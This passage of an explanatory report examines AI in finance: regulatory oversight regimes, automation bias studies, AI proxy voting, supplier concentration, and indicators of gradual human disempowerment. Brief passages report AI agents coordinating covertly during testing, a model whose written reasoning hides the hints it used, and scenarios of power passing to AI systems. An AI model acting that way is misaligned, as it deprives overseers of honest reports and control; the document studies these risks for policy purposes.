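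Bankers disagree about what the footnote means for them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that they will have to work out how to handle agentic AI on their own, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but the starting number must have been small because hardly anyone used the technology in 2021. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that general risk-management expectations and other banking rules still apply.

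The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Lenders will have to keep logs, explain a decision to the person it affects, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. They protect natural persons, so they don't cover limited companies but probably do cover sole traders. AI payment agents are not on the high-risk list.

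EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender's employee who merely passes the score on does not make it a human decision.

| Regime | The refused loan | The agent's payment | Legal force |
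|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers rules | Covered | Covered | Binding, with fines for individuals |
| US model-risk guidance | Covered, mainly at large banks | Left out | Not enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Covered from December 2027 if the borrower is a person | Not high-risk | Binding, with fines for firms |
| FSB practices | Covered | Covered | Voluntary |

### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes it as a toolkit that firms can adapt to their own risks. The first four practices concern the whole organisation and the other eight concern particular systems:

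1. The board aligns AI with the firm's strategy and its appetite for risk.
2. The firm defines who is responsible for what.
3. It includes AI in its risk management and documents the systems it uses.
4. It adapts its skills and controls as AI changes.
5. It assesses how important and how risky each use is, at the start and afterwards.
6. It selects systems that suit the task and the risk.
7. It keeps data accurate, complete and secure.
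8. It understands how well it can explain each system, and considers other controls where it can't.
9. It tests performance before and during use.
10. It matches human oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use.
11. It prepares for cyberattacks and technical failures.
12. It manages its dependence on outside suppliers.

Better data under the seventh practice might have stopped the bank from confusing the owner with her namesake. The tenth practice matters most for the £18,000 payment. The June draft listed forms of oversight ranging from approving every decision to stepping in only when necessary, along with kill switches and appeals for customers. It suggested that one or two people should approve agents' payments above a certain value, and that firms should keep an audit trail of each transaction.

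The final version goes further on AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that the triggers should depend on the risks of each application.

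In the bakery's case, a £20,000 trigger would have let the payment through. A £5,000 trigger could also have failed if the fraudster had asked for four payments of £4,500 instead. A rule that a person must approve every new payee would have stopped both the single payment and the smaller ones. Good triggers therefore depend on how a payment could go wrong as well as on its size.

The FSB also dropped the draft's idea of treating AI agents like employees. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the recommendation to adapt human resources controls to AI agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". Part of this was sensible, since a bank should give each agent an identity, limited permissions and a supervisor, as it does with new staff. But an agent may not understand, as a new clerk would, that "pay the suppliers" excludes fraudsters,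 and many agents can make the same mistake at once, which clerks rarely do. The phrase "synthetic employees" could also suggest that the agent carries some of the blame.

The final guidance instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the guidance also says that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank that approved an agent to read invoices should therefore reassess it before letting it pay them.

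### Twenty-nine seconds per decision

Most of these regimes rely at some point on a person who checks the AI's work. A reviewer who must clear 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, with an hour of breaks, has about 25 seconds for each. The loan officer in the earlier example took half an hour. At that pace, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, so the bank needs 72 reviewers who each work seven hours. If it keeps only one, she can properly review 14 cases a day, so the triggers can send her at most 1.4% of decisions.

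Longer-running agents add to the problem because a person who sees only the result of several hours' work cannot check every step that led to it. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours, though the bank's chief analytics officer said longer-running agents weren't yet secure enough for corporate use.

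Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that received correct advice throughout scored 85% on average, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

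In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong AI suggestion. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists were correct in about 80% of cases and the most experienced in 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

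Studies disagree on whether people trust machines too much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, and found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. One of the experiments included 1,345 civil servants. The finding is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers equally to people and machines still lets errors through.

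A 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues suggests that a computer aid can make people less alert. In a simple flight simulator, students without an aid noticed 97% of the critical events. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, although their instruments showed all of them.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As an AI system gets better, its reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. None of these experiments followed bank staff through months of real work, where they might learn a system's weaknesses or get bored.

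A high approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. If she approves 998 of 1,000 decisions, she may have caught the only two errors, or she may have caught two and missed eight. The FSB's draft asks firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. A bank could learn more by planting known errors in the queue, as airports do with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the bank knows she catches roughly 30% of errors like those. Without such a test, she may mainly serve as someone to blame, a role the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

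### Are machine decisions easier to examine?

People's decisions are opaque too. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking people to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected. A loan officer's explanation for refusing a loan may be no more reliable.

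A model's decision can be easier to investigate than a person's. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators can examine the training data and the goal, and run the system again with different inputs. If a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant whose file wrongly includes a namesake's bankruptcy, the bank can remove the bankruptcy and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the bank has found the cause of the refusal. A loan officer can't repeat the decision in this way, because he or she would remember the first application.

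This works best for conventional models. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by putting hints in questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning as well as the tools and data it accessed. For the £18,000 payment, the record of tools and data would be more trustworthy, because it would show that the agent opened the forged invoice just before it added the new payee.

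The bank also has to keep the records long enough to answer a later claim. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs, although banking law can require more. An English customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and by the time they do, the supplier may have retired the model, in which case nobody could run the decision again.

The customer also needs access to the records, which the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases lacked. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to find out how the algorithm worked. A baker who has lost £330 can't reasonably be expected to go to court for that information.

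## Who controls capital, infrastructure and public revenue

The bakery's owner knew that her bank had refused the loan, but if she has a pension, she will probably never hear how its managers vote on her behalf at thousands of company meetings. Fund managers have begun to use AI to decide how to cast these votes, which could change who controls companies. Power could also move to the suppliers of AI and computing. And if governments come to rely on AI profits instead of taxes on people's work, citizens could lose influence over them.

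### Who votes the shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on mergers, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Most small investors own shares through funds, so a fund manager casts their votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at the large US companies in the S&P 500. All three mainly run index funds, which buy shares in every company in an index.

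A manager with shares in thousands of companies can't study every vote, so many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have roughly 90% of this market by some estimates, according to Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* Many managers use the recommendations as their default. Brian Daly of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, pointed out in a January 2026 speech that overriding a default takes effort (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*).

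That month JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff that it would stop using proxy advisers in the United States and instead use an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings (Saini (2026), *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*). Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs the business, says the change was complete by 1 April (Erdoes (2026), *Letter to Shareholders*). The AI makes recommendations to the portfolio managers, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* This puts the tool on the second rung of the ladder of delegation, though it could be higher in practice if managers rarely disagree with it.

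Wells Fargo also dropped ISS in favor of an internal platform that runs on Broadridge technology. The switch is an example of managers leaving the proxy advisers, but it is weaker evidence of AI-guided voting.

The people whose money JPMorgan manages may gain from the change, because its analysts know the companies and can now shape the votes directly. Two advisory firms would also have less influence over the whole market if other managers did the same. But savers lose an outside opinion. JPMorgan's investment bank earns fees from many of the companies whose shares its asset managers vote, which gives the firm a reason to side with those companies' executives. In letters it has since withdrawn, the SEC let managers avoid such conflicts by outsourcing votes to proxy advisers.

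Replacing the advisers could also recreate the problem in a less visible form. If twenty managers build voting tools on the same language model, a quirk of that model could influence more votes than ISS does, and critics would have no published recommendation to challenge. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* recalls that Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, often warned about such concentration among AI providers. Daly is more enthusiastic, but says AI should support human judgement, not replace it. Mondaq advises companies to write their disclosures with AI readers in mind, and some will surely look for wording that produces a favourable AI assessment.

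Morningstar found that, in their first voting season, these changes mainly reduced the number of shareholder resolutions that came to a vote and had little effect on support for them. One large manager's switch would be hard to detect in such totals, so they are weak evidence of how Proxy IQ votes.

### Giving the vote back to savers

Funds can also offer pass-through voting, in which savers usually pick a voting policy from a short menu and the fund votes their portion accordingly. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025, *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*). By July 2026 the programme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). That is about $298,000 per participant, so much of the money probably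 belongs to wealthy investors. The most popular policy, with 38% of selections by value, was to follow each company's board.

Fulay and colleagues propose AI representatives that learn each saver's preferences and vote on every proposal. For each saver i, the system would estimate the probability πᵢ that she would support the proposal, and weight it by her share of the fund's money vᵢ. The fund's estimated support is then

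v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ.

Suppose savers with 55% of the money each have a 90% probability of supporting a proposal, those with 25% have a 40% probability, and those with 20% have a 10% probability. Estimated support is 49.5% + 10% + 2%, or 61.5%. If the fund instead counts each saver as a yes or a no, whichever is more likely, support is 55%. If it votes all its shares with the majority, support is 100%. The same opinions could therefore produce three different votes, depending on which method the system's designer chooses.

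Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might also predict some groups' views less accurately than others', or lead savers to stop paying attention to companies. They also suggest that the representative could eventually vote as the saver would if she had more time and knowledge. This goes much further, because a saver who disagrees with such a vote can't easily show that the system is wrong about what she would want if she knew more.

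Managers can also stop voting. In December 2026 the SEC said managers need not vote if they disclose this and the client agrees. Or they can use mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Both options increase the power of the shareholders who still decide how to vote. Suppose a founder owns 15% of a company, index funds own 25%, and other investors who vote own 40%. The founder has 15 of every 80 votes cast, or 19%. If the index funds abstain, she has 15 of every 55, or 27%, and mirror voting has the same effect.

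### Measuring dependence on suppliers

A bank that uses AI to vote shares or approve loans often rents the model from one company and the computers from another. Provider concentration means that many institutions depend on the same few suppliers of models, cloud computing or data. Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

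When market shares are measured in per cent, the index runs from nearly zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares contribute 2,770 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, so the market is highly concentrated, though such shares can change quickly. For cloud computing, Synergy Research Group put Amazon Web Services (AWS) at about 28% of the world market, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14% at the end of 2025. Those three contribute only about 1,420 to the index and the many smaller suppliers add little, so cloud computing is less concentrated.

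UK finance looks more concentrated than the world cloud market. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the model providers. The UK Treasury found that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four cloud companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026).

The index can also miss dependence further down the supply chain. If ten software companies each sell a tenth of all lending systems, the index is only 1,000. But if six of them build on the same language model and the other four each use a different one, the index for models is 60² + 4 × 10², or 4,000. A bank that buys from two of the six may wrongly think it has a backup.

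### What a supplier can change

When a supplier updates a model, a bank's lending decisions can change even if the bank keeps the same rules. For example, a bank might automatically approve small loans when the estimated risk of default is below 5%. If a new version of the model rates every applicant half a percentage point riskier, applicants the old version rated between 4.5% and 5% are no longer approved automatically. They are either refused or referred to a loan officer. The bank can test the new version first, but it can't keep using the old one indefinitely if the supplier retires it. The supplier may therefore affect thousands of borrowers even if it has no interest in who gets a loan.

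A supplier uses its power more deliberately when it raises its price, and high switching costs let it do so even when the bank has other suppliers to choose from. Suppose a bank pays £2 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost £3 million in software, testing and training. If the bank plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to £1 million a year more, or 50%, before the bank would save money by switching.

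Suppliers can also refuse access. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the programming company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. The next month Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A government with power over a supplier can therefore affect customers in a country that has imposed no sanctions itself.

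### The outages of 2026

In May 2026 an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia overheated, disrupting financial applications and thousands of businesses. Other AWS regions kept working, and companies that had prepared a backup could move their work there, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is AWS Down Today?* (2026). Smaller businesses suffered most, and some were offline for hours.

Microsoft had a larger failure in November, including a worldwide outage of its email service, Outlook, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren’t Pricing In* (2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the failure affected police departments, schools, governments and OpenAI. AI companies can therefore depend on the same suppliers as the banks that buy from them, although a company's models may keep running when its staff lose their email.

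Haranas attributes the year's main outages mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to attacks. He cites New Relic's estimate that the average high-impact outage costs $1.85 million an hour. New Relic sells software for preventing outages, so the figure may be high.

Outages are good evidence that customers depend on a supplier but weak evidence of the supplier's power, because suppliers gain nothing from them. A second supplier helps during outages only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. If a bank can run its payments on either of two clouds, and each fails independently for ten hours a year, both will be down at the same time for an average of about 41 seconds a year. But if the two share a component that fails for one hour a year, the bank can't make payments for that whole hour.

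### Rules for critical suppliers

In July 2026 the UK Treasury designated AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties, the first designations under a 2023 law. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can now require these companies to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report serious incidents. They can also demand information and write rules for a single provider. IBTimes UK reports that the regulators plan to spend the first year mapping risks rather than enforcing the rules.

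The rules cover only the services that matter to the stability of the financial system, and banks remain as accountable as before. The regulators' strongest sanction is to ban a supplier from serving financial firms. Banning one that thousands of firms rely on could cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent, so the threat may be a weaker deterrent than it seems.

In November 2025, the EU designated 19 companies for oversight under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. European supervisors can inspect these companies and fine them for each day they refuse to cooperate with an investigation.

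Neither regime sets prices or guarantees access on fair terms, which are mostly matters for competition and contract law. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch. A similar rule would do little for the bank in the example that would have to spend £3 million to change models, because most of that money would go on its own software, testing and training. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies on the UK list, though the Treasury can add more.

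### Governments that don't need taxpayers

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, meaning a government that lives on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its own people. Later writers applied the idea to democracy, arguing that a government that needs taxes has to keep people productive and bargain with them over how it spends their money, whereas one with oil revenue can buy support, pay for a strong police force and ignore everyone else.

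Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to AI. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, the government can tax AI and no longer depends on its citizens' earnings. They add that AI could replace officials and soldiers, who can currently refuse orders. An oil state still needs people for this work, so a government that runs on AI could depend less on its citizens than any oil state has.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then automate the jobs above them. They argue that once companies and governments earn more from AI than from people, they lose the incentive to pay for schools, health care and anything else that mainly makes people more productive. This could happen even if the people in charge aren't cruel, because investing in AI would bring higher returns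 than investing in people.

Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing work. In 2023, social security contributions supplied about 25% of tax revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and personal income tax about 24%. Most of that income tax falls on wages, though some falls on pensions and investments. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US federal government received about half its revenue from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and roughly 9% from corporate income tax. Taxes on consumption also depend on wages, because people spend what they earn.

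Suppose a country collects £340 billion a year in tax, half of it from work. If a tenth of its workers strike for a year, the government loses £17 billion, or 5% of its revenue. If AI reduces the taxes from work to £34 billion but total revenue stays the same, a strike by a tenth of workers costs the government £3.4 billion, or 1%.

But total revenue might fall. Suppose AI moves £100 billion of income from wages, taxed at 35%, to company profits, taxed at 25%. The government loses £10 billion a year. If foreign AI suppliers earn £60 billion of those profits and pay tax on them elsewhere, the loss rises to £25 billion. A country that imports its AI could therefore have a poorer government instead of a richer, less accountable one.

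### Does resource money really weaken democracy?

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) supported the theory with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income and religion. But oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that such comparisons don't account for.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back as far as 1800 to study how individual countries changed as their resource income rose and fell. They found that resource wealth did not promote dictatorship and may even have helped democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that resource wealth began to harm democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right,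 AI profits would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government managed to collect those profits.

Jonathan Weigel tested the link between taxation and representation more directly in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where most people had never paid formal taxes. He randomly varied property tax collection across 356 neighbourhoods. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend town hall meetings or submit an evaluation of the government. Taxing people made them demand more from the state, but this doesn't establish that citizens of an old democracy would demand less if their taxes fell.

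Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969. It now has a public investment fund worth about $2 trillion, roughly four times the country's yearly output, and a rule that the government should spend only about 3% of the fund a year on average. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its strong institutions. But oil added to the income of Norwegians, who kept their jobs and still pay high taxes, whereas AI might replace much of people's work. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not that it could do so when few of its citizens earn wages.

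Ireland shows a milder form of dependence. Ten companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of its corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government fought the order in court for eight years and lost. It said it was defending its tax system, and it probably also wanted to reassure other investors. Ireland remained a healthy democracy throughout. In the invented country, if five AI companies each paid £20 billion in tax, any one of them could threaten to leave, and the government would lose more revenue than if a tenth of all workers went on strike.

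### Spreading the ownership

Citizens could also own part of the capital directly. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large US companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund that would distribute the shares to all adults. If people kept their shares, they would own about 22% of each company after ten years. OpenAI could become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so Altman has an interest in making that prospect acceptable.

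The United States has begun a much smaller scheme, in which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born a citizen from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, the money grows to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to replace a wage. The money is invested in index funds, so the child owns the shares but a fund manager votes them, or may now choose not to vote.

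A national fund could pay more, but one that pays out 3% a year would need about £5,700 billion to replace the £170 billion that the invented country raises from work. That is nearly six times the country's yearly output, a ratio well above Norway's. A country could hardly save that much in advance, but it might build up such a fund if AI made it much richer first.

Payments from a public fund also depend on politicians. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. It paid $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, after lawmakers decided how much the state needed for other purposes. Drago and Laine worry that people who live on such a dividend would have little to bargain with if the government cut it. They would prefer to spread AI tools that make ordinary workers more productive, so that companies and governments still need people. This would preserve more bargaining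 power than a dividend, if workers using these tools can compete with AI working alone.

### A few people or AI systems

Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few people will gain power over everyone else, while Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which no human is in control. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart from the outside because most people lose influence in both.

| | Power passes to a few people | Power passes to AI systems |
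|---|---|---|
| Capital | A few fund managers decide most votes, and AI does their research | Managers accept the AI's votes because nobody at the firm can judge them |
| Infrastructure | A supplier's executives raise prices or cut off a customer | The supplier's AI sets the terms, and its executives don't understand why |
| Public revenue | Ministers live on AI taxes and ignore voters | Ministers approve budgets that only an AI system could have written |

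One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change if someone replaced the person in charge. If a new head of voting at JPMorgan would change how the firm votes, whoever holds that job has real power. If the votes would stay the same until someone changed the model, much of the power lies with the system and with whoever can alter it. The Windsurf and Nayara cases belong in the first column because executives decided to cut off access. Proxy IQ probably does too, as long as portfolio managers judge its recommendations for themselves.

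The remedies also differ. Breaking up a supplier or spreading its shares among citizens takes power away from a few owners. But if ten million new shareholders all let the same AI decide their votes, control is still concentrated. Keeping people who can judge and reject the AI's advice addresses that problem, but it doesn't help everyone else if those people all work for one company or minister.

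A few powerful people could also lose control themselves. A minister who replaces reluctant officials with AI no longer has to persuade them, but she loses the people who might have told her the system was wrong.

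## Why slow changes are hard to evaluate, and which indicators could reveal them

We can learn who has power today by asking what would change if someone replaced the person in charge. To notice a gradual loss of control, we have to repeat the question for years and compare the answers. We can do this with indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly to detect change. Banks, regulators and statistics offices already collect many of them, but slow changes are unusually hard to measure.

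### Early ignorance and late dependence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but by the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When a bank first lets an AI system approve loans, it can return those decisions to its loan officers the same day, but it can't know how the system will cope with a recession. After a recession the bank will know, but by then it may have no loan officers left to take over.

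Something similar happened with buy now, pay later credit, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. It took about six years to come under FCA regulation, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026), and by then millions of people were using it. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), responds to AI's speed by putting more weight on competition, collaboration and awareness of risks across the whole system.

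Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse, because some will turn out to be wrong. Waiting for better evidence works poorly when the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. Breeden said in June 2026 that advances that spring had surprised the Bank of England, and that it should be prepared for more.

### Why past data can mislead

Suppose a regulator requires a person to approve every business loan above £50,000. Banks automated 4,000 such loans last year, so the regulator expects 4,000 extra reviews. But once the rule applies, banks split many £60,000 loans into two of £30,000 or offer £49,000 instead, and people review only 1,000. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised economic forecasting for relying on patterns in past data, which reflect how people behaved under the old rules, even though people adapt when the rules change. The underwriters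 at the US car lender, who approved so many loans just below a limit, had adapted in much the same way.

Past data can still be useful despite the Lucas critique. The number of loans that banks automated last year is a poor guide to what they will do under a new rule, but the amount they lose when a customer has to wait a day is a better guide because it helps explain why they automate and how hard they would try to avoid the rule.

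Even without a new rule, it is hard to tell what automation caused, because there may be no unaffected institution to compare with. For example, two banks might each lend to 1,000 businesses, of which 40 default. The first bank then introduces a better model, wins some of the second bank's safest customers and leaves it with the riskiest. Defaults fall to 30 at the first bank and rise to 50 at the second. Comparing the two banks suggests that the model prevents 20 defaults per 1,000 loans, but total defaults are still 80. If the second bank also automates a year later, there is no longer a bank without a model to compare with.

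Outages of AI tools sometimes allow a brief comparison of markets with and without them. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper that found that trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices all changed when ChatGPT was unavailable. This is good evidence that some investors trade with its help. But an outage of a few hours can't show how ten years of using it affects investors' own skills.

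### Baselines, targets and growth figures

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they underestimated the long decline. A bank could make the same mistake. If people make 80% of its lending decisions and that share shrinks by a twentieth each year, it will be 29% after 20 years. If five heads of lending serve four years each, each will see the share fall by less than a fifth, and perhaps none will think the fall worth reporting to the board. The bank can avoid this by comparing every figure with the one from the same early year and keeping its definitions the same. The definitions in the UK surveys of AI in finance changed between 2024 and 2026.

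An indicator can also stop working because people try to improve their score on it. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The US bank Wells Fargo gave its staff targets for the number of products they sold to each customer. Staff met them partly by opening accounts customers had not asked for, up to 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate. The number of accounts per customer had presumably been a fair sign of a good relationship before it became a target. If a regulator required loan officers to override at least 5% of an AI system's proposals, the officers could comply by refusing good loans.

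Growth figures can look healthy while people lose influence. Suppose a bank lends £10 billion, of which people approve £9 billion and an AI system approves the rest. The bank might then double its lending to £20 billion and let people approve half. Lending and profits are up, and people approve £1 billion more than before, so they may not feel that they have lost anything. But the AI system now approves ten times as much as it did. Kulveit and colleagues expect national output to hide a loss of influence in the same way, because it measures how much an economy produces, not who decides what to produce.

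### What tests of a single model miss

Developers and banks mostly test one AI system at a time. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported that OpenAI's agents had found ways to communicate and act together during testing (*Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, War on the Rocks).

Agents can also cause harm as a group without communicating. A bank might test a trading agent in a simulated market and find that it sells £2 million of shares after a 3% fall. The price hardly moves, so the agent passes. If 100 firms use copies of the agent, a real 3% fall triggers £200 million of sales. Testing each copy separately would not reveal this combined effect, because every copy would pass.

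Many AI tools combine several models that suppliers can update separately. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), which advises the Bank of England and the FCA, therefore wanted firms to test the whole system as well as each part. A separate consortium workshop looked at how shared technology could create common points of failure across firms, and proposed a way to classify how individual firms might respond.

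Regulators see more of the market than any firm does. The FCA draws on about a billion rows of data a day, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), and is building an agent to help monitor wholesale markets. But according to Mondaq, the FCA's own study of emerging technology warns that current systems may not detect market manipulation that arises unintentionally when many agents interact. One reason is that trading programs at two firms can have different names but use the same language model.

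### Three measures of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose three economic indicators of disempowerment: AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

Economists usually divide national income between labour and capital, and Kulveit and colleagues want AI to have its own category. AI's share is hard to measure because the price of AI can differ from the cost of the work it replaces. If a bank replaces loan officers who cost £600,000 a year with software that costs £200,000, AI's contribution is £200,000 when measured by what the bank pays and £600,000 when measured by the cost of the work replaced. Competition between suppliers might then cut the price to £20,000, which would reduce AI's contribution by 90% on the first measure even though the software made as many decisions as before. A low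 AI share of GDP could therefore mean that AI does little or that it is cheap.

The share of decisions made by AI is closer to what we want to know, but someone has to judge who really made each one. A board could test this on a random sample of cases by having directors write down their own choice before they see the AI's proposal. If their choice matches the proposal in 70 of 100 cases, but they approve 99 of 100 when they see the proposal first, the proposals change roughly 29 decisions in every 100. The directors may be right to change their minds, so this figure measures the AI's influence but not whether that influence is harmful.

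Unsupervised spending is the easiest of the three to count, because a payment leaves a record. If agents spend £100 million a month through a bank and customers approve £80 million of it, the other £20 million is unsupervised. But according to Mondaq's *FCA Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026), the FCA's study suggests people may come to approve their agents' requests as casually as they accept cookies on websites. Much of the £80 million could then be unsupervised too.

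Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence spreads from one area to another, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. Banks can already use AI to write to their regulator, and the FCA has announced plans to use generative AI to review documents that firms send it. It would be useful to count how many of those documents nobody reads closely at either the firm or the FCA.

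### What regulators can already count

The FSB's indicators are less ambitious and more practical. It distinguishes direct indicators, such as an inventory of how each firm uses AI, from proxies, such as patents and job advertisements. The proxies are easy to collect but can mislead. Among the largest US banks, AI's share of patent applications grew for years, then levelled off in the three years before the report, while generative AI was spreading. Patent data can miss this kind of adoption because a bank that rents a model from a supplier has nothing to patent.

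Figures that are published often also tend to lack detail. The US Census Bureau surveys companies every two weeks on whether they use AI and whether they plan to within six months, but the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly and has no question about how much authority the AI has. Financial authorities ask more detailed questions, but much less often. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

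Inconsistent definitions also make changes hard to measure. Some firms that modify an outside supplier's model still call it a third-party model, while others call it their own. If a bank starts calling such a model its own, it appears to depend less on suppliers although nothing else has changed.

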